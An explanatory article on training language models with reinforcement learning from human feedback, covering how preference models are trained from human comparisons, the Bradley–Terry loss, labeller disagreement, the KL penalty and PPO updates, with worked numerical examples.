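# Training a language model by reinforcement learning against a separate preference model

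## What is a preference model, and why use its score as a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The language model, called the generator, writes the answers. A separate preference model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number that estimates how much people would like that answer. Developers first train the preference model on people's comparisons of answers, then train the generator to write answers that score highly.

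Most papers call the preference model a "reward model", because its score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. The two names mean the same thing here. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes a model of human preferences that acts as a reward function. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "learned preference models" for models that replace a hand-written reward.

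RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between fine-tuning on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable results.

### From predicting text to answering people

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

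P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A computer writes by drawing one token from the distribution, adding it to the text and repeating. The same prompt can therefore yield many different answers, some better than others, and RLHF depends on that variety.

In pretraining, engineers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Its output begins with George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues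 (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a webpage differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

The usual first fix is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and training continues as before on those answers. The model learns the format of a reply and a fair amount about what a good one contains.

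### Where imitation falls short

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give several reasons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* why copying human answers is a poor substitute for writing good ones. The main one is that the training objective doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. Suppose the human answer contains the word "Tuesday", and the model splits its probability evenly between "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". Its penalty is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The penalty is the same if the human wrote "big" elsewhere and the model splits its probability evenly between "big" and "large", even though choosing "large" would be harmless and choosing "Wednesday" would give the wrong day.

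Imitation also forces the model to put probability on every example in the set, including the bad ones. During fine-tuning, the model always continues text that a person wrote, but afterwards it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, which can make its output worse.

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes a complete answer, the answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Nobody has to write an example answer. Lambert points out that the score applies to the whole response and that the generator also learns what to avoid.

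There is some evidence that learning from preferences works better than imitation. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic compared several training objectives and found that a model trained to rank answers did much better than one trained by imitation. The comparison is less conclusive for summarisation, because Stiennon and colleagues could not afford the obvious control of spending the same human effort on high-quality written examples and fine-tuning on those.

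### Where the score comes from

The easiest way to score a text is with a formula. For summaries the standard formula was ROUGE, which counts how many word sequences from a human-written summary also appear in the machine-written one. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. The rank correlation was below 0.3 for every version of ROUGE they tried, and about 60% of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE were not good by the human ratings. Training a model to maximize such a score would do little to make it write what people want.

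The other source is a person, who could score each answer as the generator produces it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called this "prohibitively expensive", and the figures for text support this. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained their generator for 2 million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one answer. They had at most 60,000 human labels, or one for every 33 episodes. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. At that pace, 2 million judgements would take between 1,700 and 2,800 hours, and reading an article with its summaries takes far longer than watching a clip. A second training run would need just as many new judgements.

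A preference model learns from the 60,000 labels and then scores the 2 million answers using only computation. However, the generator is now trained on an estimate of human judgement, which can be wrong, especially for answers unlike any that people have judged.

### Why people compare answers instead of marking them

Ziegler and colleagues first had labellers score answers out of ten, but switched to having them choose the best of four. Good labellers often used the scale differently, so their scores had to be adjusted before being pooled. Scores also clustered around 7 and 8, which let careless labellers pass the quality checks with a simple strategy, and they drifted during training as labellers got used to the generator's changing output. Choosing the best of four avoided most of these problems. Although scores carry more information in principle, comparisons proved almost as useful as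 exact numbers in tests with simulated labels.

Christiano and colleagues also found that people compare more consistently than they score, which is the stronger reason to use comparisons. It is less clear that models learn better from comparisons once the labels exist. In Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores, but in their Atari games neither was consistently better. Böhm and colleagues had only ratings, on a three-point scale. Training on which of two summaries had the higher rating gave a slightly higher correlation with human judgement than training on the ratings themselves (0.505 against 0.487).

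People often disagree even when they only have to compare answers. When Ziegler and colleagues labelled samples themselves, any two of them chose the same answer out of four about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Stiennon and colleagues worked more closely with their labellers and compared answers in pairs. Their researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

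Turning comparisons into one number per answer also assumes that preferences form a single order. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three choices. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests this on four datasets built to contain such cycles. Single-score models reached between 50% and 63% accuracy, while a model that compares answers without reducing each to one score reached 100%. The paper uses the name "general preference model" only for the second model, not for the single-score models.

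### One prompt through the three stages

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a nervous 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach with a girl the next day. The model receives the post as its prompt and must summarise it in fewer than 48 tokens.

The researchers fine-tune the generator on the filtered dataset of about 123,000 posts, each with a summary by its author, setting aside roughly 5% for validation. The summaries vary in quality. For example, the nervous man's summary describes a first date after three years in a relationship, but omits that he has never been on a date. A generator trained on summaries like this learns their mistakes as well as their style.

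The preference model learns from labellers' choices between summaries. Suppose the generator produces two summaries of a post. Summary A mentions a date at the beach and asks what to bring. Summary B adds that it is the poster's first date ever. A labeller reads the post and picks B. The preference model takes the post with each summary and returns a score, and training adjusts the model's weights so that B's score tends to be higher. After training on tens of thousands of such choices across many posts, the model can score a summary that no labeller has seen.

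Reinforcement learning then trains the generator on the preference model's score, with no further input from the labellers. The generator writes a summary of a post, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the generator's weights slightly towards summaries that score well. This happens about a million times, across the whole range of posts. The summary that Stiennon and colleagues print from their finished 6.7-billion-parameter generator mentions the first ever date, the cycling and the nerves. They chose the post because it was short, so this example is only an illustration.

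Ouyang and colleagues put GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, through the same stages on prompts of every kind and named the result InstructGPT. Their human effort went into the first two stages:

| Stage | What people supply | Model in training | Training prompts for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Written answers | Generator | About 13,000 |
| Preference modelling | Rankings of several answers | Preference model | 33,000 |
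| Reinforcement learning | No labels, only prompts | Generator | 31,000 |

Developers can repeat the last two stages, with people comparing answers from the improved generator.

### Measuring how far the generator has moved

Reinforcement learning can carry the generator a long way from where it started. To keep track, developers hold on to a frozen copy from before this stage, the reference model, and measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Take an answer that the trained generator has written. Divide the probability that the trained generator gives it by the probability that the reference model gives it, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this over many answers:

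KL = average of log [ P_trained(y | x) / P_reference(y | x) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the trained generator and the reference model are identical. A value of 0.69 means that the generator's answers are typically twice as probable under its own distribution as under the reference model's. In training, developers subtract a multiple of the divergence, called the KL penalty, from the reward. One reason is that the preference model learned from answers close to the reference model's, and its scores are less trustworthy for answers that differ more from those.

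A preference model can also improve answers without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the generator writes n answers to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The generator's weights don't change, but each answer shown requires the computation of generating n answers. The method changes the output distribution only modestly. Its KL divergence from the ordinary generator is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for the best of 8 and 5.2 for the best of 512. After reinforcement learning, Stiennon and colleagues' final generators had KL divergences of 14 and 18.

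### Before large language models

The method comes from robotics and games. Earlier researchers had trained agents on human ratings and rankings, mostly in small problems with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the idea to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one-to-two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. A network learned a reward from these choices while the agent trained on that reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

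With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but easy to see which of two attempts is closer. The team had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

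Two groups applied the idea to text generation in 2019. Böhm and colleagues built their scorer on BERT, a Google network that reads text but is not designed to write it, and left BERT's weights unchanged. They used the scores to train two summarisers, one that selects sentences from the article and one that selects and then rephrases them. People rated the resulting summaries higher than those from summarisers trained on ROUGE. Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for both the preference model and the generator. Their preference model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that returns a number instead of token probabilities, and the generator started from the same weights.

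Both arrangements worked well enough to train on, but neither group tested its choice against the other's, so these results don't settle how similar the two models should be in architecture, size and starting weights. A preference model must be capable enough to assess whatever the generator writes, which favours a similar model of comparable ability. But a similar model may also share the generator's weaknesses, and it would then give high scores to the mistakes it should catch.

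## How is a preference model trained from human comparisons?

Later OpenAI groups built their preference models as Ziegler and colleagues had, by giving a pretrained language model a new final layer. Developers keep the rest of the network because it already represents a good deal about its input text.

### From token probabilities to a single score

The model represents each token of the text as a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers update using the tokens that came before. In the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, each vector holds 1,280 numbers. The final layer, called the unembedding layer, uses about 64 million weights to convert the vector into one number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Those numbers determine the probabilities of the next token.

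To make a preference model, developers remove the unembedding layer and put in a layer with one output. This layer multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₂₈₀h₁₂₈₀

Here r is the score of answer y to prompt x, h is the vector at the last token of the answer, and w is the set of new weights. The score is computed from the last token's vector because these models process text from left to right, so only that vector draws on the whole prompt and answer. A score from an earlier token would miss, for example, a false claim in the closing sentence.

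The new weights start out random, so the first scores are meaningless. Training then adjusts them along with the rest of the network, whereas Böhm and colleagues left BERT's weights unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues found that the random initial weights and the order of the data affected the result, so they trained 3 to 10 copies and kept the one that did best on comparisons held back from training.

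### The Bradley–Terry loss

A label records only which answer won, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things by paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another item is its share of their combined strength. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, still treat this as the standard formulation for preference models, with e raised to the score as the strength:

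P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

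loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose A 73% of the time. If the labeller does choose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Larger gaps make a correct prediction slightly cheaper and a wrong one much more expensive:

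| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer | Loss if the labeller agrees | Loss if the labeller disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Each training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's. The adjustment is proportional to the probability the model had given to the labeller making the opposite choice. In the example, that probability is 0.27 if the labeller chooses A and 0.73 if the labeller chooses B. Once the gap between the scores reaches 4, another label favouring the higher-scored answer barely changes them.

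The score gap is also the logarithm of the predicted odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, so it can be converted into a probability. Stiennon and colleagues scored the summaries they had excluded from their dataset for being too short or too long, and these averaged more than 0.5 below the ones they kept. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1, or a 62% preference for the summaries they kept.

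### Setting the zero point

Adding 100 to both scores in a comparison doesn't change the gap between them, the prediction or the loss. Training therefore determines how far apart the scores of two answers to the same prompt should be, but not their overall level. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this level can differ from one prompt to the next. A poem that scores 3 therefore isn't necessarily a better answer to its prompt than a recipe that scores 1 is to its own.

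Reinforcement learning uses the score itself, so developers set the zero point of the scale before they start. Ouyang and colleagues add a constant to the scores so that their labellers' answers average 0, and Stiennon and colleagues do the same with the human-written summaries in their dataset. A positive score then means, roughly, that the preference model rates an answer above a typical human one.

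Ziegler and colleagues also fixed the spread, normalizing the scores so that those for the original model's answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They retrained their preference model 19 times as new labels came in, each time with a fresh random output layer, and wanted the scale to stay the same. The scale matters because doubling every score shifts the balance between the reward and the KL penalty just as halving the penalty's strength would.

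Subtracting one constant from every score can't correct levels that differ between prompts. Fan and colleagues instead add a term to the loss that grows with the square of each score, which pulls all scores towards zero during training. They tested this with best-of-n sampling on school maths problems. With the extra term, accuracy rose with n and then levelled off. Without it, accuracy peaked at a small n and eventually fell below that of picking an answer at random. They think this happens because a few answers get spuriously high scores and best-of-n sampling finds them. Their training data was unusually noisy, so the benefit may be smaller with careful human labels.

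### Choosing one answer or ranking nine

Reading a prompt takes a labeller time, and it makes sense to get more than one comparison out of it. Ziegler and colleagues showed four answers and asked for the best. Their loss extends the Bradley–Terry rule to four options:

P(answer i is chosen) = e^r(i) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4))

With two answers, this is the same formula as before. If one answer scores 1.2 and the other three score 0.2 each, the model gives the first a 48% chance of being chosen. If the labeller chooses it, the loss is 0.74.

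Choosing the best of four answers gives no order among the other three. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers for a full ranking of four to nine answers and trained on every pair in it except those marked as tied. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs before ties are dropped.

| Labeller's task | Possible results | Pairs with a known winner |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of 2 | 2 | 1 |
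| Choose the best of 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Rank 4 | 24 | 6 |
| Rank 9 | 362,880 | 36 |

Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs, but these give less information than 36 separate judgements because some pairs follow from others. If a labeller puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways, while 36 independent choices have about 69 billion possible outcomes.

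This overlap caused trouble when Ouyang and colleagues at first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. In a ranking of nine, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so the model could be trained on the same answer in eight separate updates during a single pass through the data. Their preference models already tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once, learning peculiarities of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Shuffling the pairs caused the same kind of repetition within one pass.

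Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. The model scores each of the nine answers once, and training uses those scores to compute the loss for all 36 pairs and puts the average into a single update. This also saves computation, because the model processes each answer once instead of eight times. Since the loss is averaged over pairs, a prompt with nine answers counts no more than a prompt with four. A batch of 64 prompts could still contain up to 2,304 comparisons.

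### How much labellers disagree

Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors and gave them detailed instructions, yet any two of the labellers who produced training data agreed only 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The gap between researchers and labellers was wider in earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues, who agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of four-way choices about the sentiment of a text and 46% of those about summaries. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, so the labellers were partly applying a different standard.

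Some disagreement comes from a lack of shared criteria. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons first. They gave their labellers paid training, answered questions in a shared chat room and had them write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still collected only one label for most comparisons, because they preferred labelling three comparisons once to labelling one more reliably.

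Discarding low-confidence labels did not help. Labellers had rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the labels they were less sure of were less useful than the others but still useful. Excluding the labellers who agreed least with the rest did not help either.

Disagreement between labellers limits how accurate any preference model can appear. If every comparison is equally hard, 72.6% agreement implies that each labeller picks the more popular answer about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. If some comparisons are obvious and the rest are coin tosses, labellers pick the more popular answer about 73% of the time. A model that always picked the more popular answer would therefore match between 73% and 84% of individual labels. Ouyang and colleagues' preference models matched 72.4%, which could be close to the limit or more than ten points below it.

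### What disagreement does to the score

Random mistakes by labellers shrink the gaps between scores. If labellers click the wrong answer one time in ten, an answer that everyone prefers wins only 90% of the labels, and the score gap that best fits those labels is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. An answer with a dangerous error and one with an obvious but harmless error can then end up equally far below a good answer. The mistakes don't reverse the order, though, and more data makes the estimate steadier.

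Errors that labellers share are worse, because more labels only reinforce them. For example, InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, and it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what is known. Labellers may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, which the preference model then learned to score higher. The instructions also affected the score by having labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data. In the final evaluations, labellers did the reverse.

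Averaging over people with different tastes also hides how strongly they disagree. Imagine that 60% of labellers firmly prefer a blunt answer and 40% firmly prefer a gentle one. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The gap would be the same if every labeller were nearly indifferent and chose the blunt answer six times in ten. A generator that always answers bluntly gives 40% of people the answer they dislike in the first case, but disappoints nobody much in the second. With one label per comparison, developers can't tell the two cases apart.

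Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that when a text particularly affects a minority group, labels from its members might deserve more weight. They also tested whether their preference models could predict the choices of people whose labels were not used in training, by dividing the labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. But the fifth group came from the same pool of about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, working under the same instructions. The result is some evidence that the models would predict the preferences of new contractors from that pool, but much weaker evidence that they would predict those of the public.

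### More passes through the data

Human comparisons are expensive, and adding more of them improves the preference model's accuracy slowly. When Stiennon and colleagues varied their training set from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, each doubling raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, gaining five more points would take over twenty times as many comparisons.

All three OpenAI groups trained their preference models for a single epoch, one pass through the data, although reusing the labels would have required only more computation. Ouyang and colleagues report that the loss on held-out comparisons soon became clearly worse with further epochs.

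Malik and colleagues have since found that a second epoch can help. They trained many preference models, varying the starting model, dataset and settings, and tested them on a benchmark in which a model must usually score the one correct answer above three wrong ones. Of the 18 best models, one for each combination of starting model and training data, eight had trained for two epochs. Several models trained for more than one epoch also worked well as the reward in PPO. These results support trying a second epoch, but not using one by default.

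The two findings may be compatible, because the groups measured different things. A model that becomes overconfident incurs a large loss on each pair it misranks, so its overall loss can rise even if it still ranks as many pairs correctly. Ouyang and colleagues saw something similar in supervised fine-tuning. The generator's held-out loss got worse after one epoch, but people preferred its answers after more training, and the team settled on 16 epochs.

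The choice of comparisons also matters. Malik and colleagues used two existing collections of comparisons. One gave better results on safety and staying on the question, and the other on factual accuracy. Combining them gave a higher average than either alone for every starting model they tried.

### Learning from text that nobody labelled for the purpose

Askell and colleagues added a stage between pretraining and training on human comparisons, which they called preference model pretraining. Public websites contain millions of rough comparisons. Users vote answers on Stack Exchange and comments on Reddit up or down, and Wikipedia editors reverse bad edits. The researchers trained preference models first on pairs from these sources, then on a much smaller set of comparisons made for the task. The added stage reduced the number of purpose-made comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy.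 Reddit votes are a poor guide to what makes a good assistant, but the later stage can correct for that.

Fan and colleagues train a preference model without any judgements. They cut mathematical web pages into short passages and split each passage in two. The first half is the prompt, the second half is the chosen answer, and the second halves of the other passages in the batch are the rejected answers. A batch of 32 passages therefore yields 992 comparisons. The loss is again Bradley–Terry, with the added term that keeps scores near zero.

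After 11 million tokens of this, a preference model built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, gained up to 7.7 points on Malik and colleagues' benchmark and up to 16.1 on its maths questions. These gains depended on rejected continuations that were hard to tell from the true one. When the researchers cut passages only at the ends of sentences, which left each batch with text from unrelated pages, the average gain shrank to 0.8. The Llama-based model's final score was still low at 36.2, compared with about 25 for guessing and about 77 for the best models. A version built on the larger, already post-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.0.

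They then used the Qwen version as the reward in reinforcement learning and compared it with a control, the same network with its random output layer and no preference training. On a set of competition maths problems, a generator with 3 billion parameters rose from 26.8% to 42.0% with the trained preference model and to 39.9% with the control. Across two generators and two maths tests, the trained preference model beat the control every time, but by only 0.7 to 2.1 points. Most of the improvement in the smaller generator therefore came from something other than what the preference model had learned from the web pages.

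## How does reinforcement learning use the score?

After training the preference model, developers freeze its weights and use its scores to train the generator. They can't directly calculate how each weight in the generator should change to raise the score, because the generator picks its tokens by random draw. Reinforcement learning instead uses the scores of answers the generator has already written.

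### One training step

With PPO, the algorithm behind the early systems, a single step runs as follows:

1. The training program draws a prompt at random.
2. The generator writes an answer, and the program records the probability of each token.
3. The frozen preference model takes the prompt with the finished answer and returns one score.
4. The reference model computes the probability it would have given to each token of that answer. The program uses the difference to work out the KL penalty and subtracts it from the score.
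5. A value network predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. Comparing these predictions with the actual reward gives each token an advantage, a number for how much better than expected things went.
6. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. It also corrects the value network's predictions.

In practice the program handles many answers at once. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected answers in batches of 512, divided each batch into eight groups of 64, and updated the generator after each group. Their run of 256,000 answers therefore took 500 batches and 4,000 updates, and each of the 31,000 prompts was used about eight times.

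Developers can also override the score with simple rules. Ziegler and colleagues wanted summaries of a certain length, so they gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without a line break between tokens 55 and 75.

### The reward formula

The reward for an answer is its score minus the KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ P_trained(y | x) / P_reference(y | x) ]

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer scores 1.5 and the generator is now 20 times as likely as the reference model to write it. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so with β at 0.05 the penalty is 0.15 and the reward is 1.35. If the generator has become less likely than the reference model to write the answer, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a small bonus. Averaged over many answers, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence.

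The log ratio for an answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so the program can apply the penalty token by token. It assigns the score only at the last token, because the preference model rates whole answers.

Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, because the preference model's scores are less reliable for unfamiliar answers. The section "What happens when the generator is optimised too hard against the preference model?" covers this problem.

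The penalty also preserves variety. Without it, the generator would get the highest average reward by always writing the single top-scoring answer to each prompt. The term −β log P_trained(y | x) in the formula is large when the generator gives an answer a low probability, so on average it rewards the generator for spreading its probability over many answers. Stiennon and colleagues call this term an entropy bonus; entropy is a measure of that spread.

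In some tasks, the penalty supplies part of the goal. Ziegler and colleagues trained a generator to continue passages from novels in a positive tone, and asked labellers to judge only the tone. They relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic, because the reference model gives incoherent text a low probability. When they removed the penalty, one continuation contained the words "These These These".

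### The best generator under the penalty

The reward formula has an exact optimum. Take a single prompt and suppose that P(y), the probability of each answer y, could take any value. The average reward is then

J = Σ P(y) × [ r(y) − β log ( P(y) / P_reference(y) ) ]

where Σ means a sum over all possible answers. The probabilities that make J as large as possible are

P*(y) = P_reference(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

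where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, take the logarithm of both sides and rearrange:

r(y) = β log ( P*(y) / P_reference(y) ) + β log Z

Substituting this for r(y) in J cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

J = β log Z − β Σ P(y) log ( P(y) / P*(y) )

The sum is the KL divergence between P and P*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and P* are identical. Since β log Z doesn't depend on P, the average reward is highest when P equals P*.

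For example, suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B a probability of 0.1, and the preference model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With β at 0.5, B's weight is 0.1 × e^(1/0.5) = 0.739 and A's stays at 0.9, so B's probability rises to 0.739 / (0.739 + 0.9), or 45%. With β at 0.1, B's probability rises above 99.9%.

| β | Factor applied to B | Probability of B at the optimum | KL divergence |
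|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 2.30 |

With β at 0.5, a generator that always wrote B would have an average reward of 1 − 0.5 × log 10, or −0.15. That is lower than the 0.10 it would get by not changing and the 0.25 it would get at the optimum.

A score gap of 1 means that about 73% of labellers would choose B. But when β is small, such as 0.1, the best generator writes B almost every time, including for the 27% who would choose A.

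The formula also implies that an answer the reference model could never write keeps a probability of zero, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels when they are made to add up to 1. Differences in the overall level of scores between prompts therefore don't affect the optimum, although the value network has to learn those levels.

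The early systems used small values of β, with Stiennon and colleagues choosing 0.05 and Ouyang and colleagues 0.02. At the optimum for a β of 0.05, an extra point of score multiplies an answer's probability, relative to the others, by about 485 million. Training usually stops well short of that optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward for a small generator trained on an automatic measure of sentiment. After 2 million continuations, the generator's reward was still clearly below that estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap. How far the generator moves therefore depends on the length of training as well as on β. Direct preference optimisation, covered in "When can a separate preference model be left out?", uses the same formula to train a generator directly on comparisons.

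### Adjusting the penalty during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they chose a target divergence instead and let the program adjust β:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

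The target divergence for positive continuations was 10. If the divergence reaches 15, the error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the divergence is 9.5, the error is −0.05 and β falls by 0.5%. Each adjustment is at most 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 adjustments. The limit keeps the penalty from swinging back and forth in response to one unusual batch.

The method makes runs comparable, but someone must still choose the target. Ziegler and colleagues set it to 10 for positive continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. For summaries, they kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

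### Which tokens deserve the credit

The value network helps to work out which of an answer's tokens earned its score. At each point in the answer it predicts V, the total reward still to come. The surprise at a token is

surprise = reward at this token + V after the token − V before the token

The advantage of a token adds up its own surprise and those of later tokens, with less weight on the more distant ones:

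advantage = surprise now + λ × next surprise + λ² × the one after + …

Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", each word is one token, and the KL penalty is negligible. The generator writes "It is Canberra", and the preference model scores it 1.5. If the value network predicted 0.5 before each word, the surprises are 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages are 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00.

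In a single answer, the words "It is" seem to get too much credit, nearly as much as "Canberra", but the adjustments to them cancel out over many answers. Suppose the generator writes "It is Sydney" just as often as "It is Canberra", with a score of −0.5. The advantages for the Sydney answer are −0.90, −0.95 and −1.00, which offset the credit "It is" gets from the Canberra answer. Meanwhile, "Canberra" keeps getting more probable and "Sydney" less.

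With λ at 1, every token would get full credit or blame for everything that came after it, and random variation late in an answer would add noise to the training of early tokens. With λ at 0.95, a surprise 40 tokens later carries only 13% of its full weight. The credit given to early tokens then depends more on the value network's predictions, so errors in those predictions do more harm.

### Where the value network starts

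Developers train the value network to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both started it as a copy of the preference model. This helps because the preference model already converts a prompt and an answer into a number on the right scale, and the value network has to learn to make the same kind of estimate from an unfinished answer. A network with random weights would make poor predictions at first, so the generator's early updates would use misleading advantages.

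Ziegler and colleagues used one network as both generator and value network. This saves memory, but each correction to the value predictions also changes weights that the generator uses to write. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network its own parameters because they found that early updates to a shared network could damage the pretrained generator. In their comparison, separate networks reached clearly higher reward. Some of that gain may have come from the starting weights, since only a separate value network can start as a copy of the preference model.

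### PPO's clipped update

The simplest update increases the log probability of each token in proportion to its advantage, then discards the answers and generates new ones. Generating answers is slow, so developers would like to use each batch for several updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that doing this with the simple method often changes the generator so much that it ruins performance. PPO limits the change by tracking the ratio q between a token's current probability and its probability when the generator wrote it:

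objective = min [ q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ]

A is the token's advantage. The clip function replaces any q outside the given range with the nearest end of the range. Ouyang and colleagues used an ε of 0.2, so the range was 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the generator wrote it:

| Advantage | Probability now | q × A | Clipped q × A | Objective | Effect on the token |
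|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises its probability |
| +1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 0.15 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers its probability |
| −1 | 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

Once a good token's probability passes 0.12, raising it further doesn't increase the objective, so the token stops contributing to the update. A bad token stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.08. In the third row, a bad token has become more probable, perhaps as a side effect of changes to other tokens. Taking the smaller of the two values keeps the correction at full strength there.

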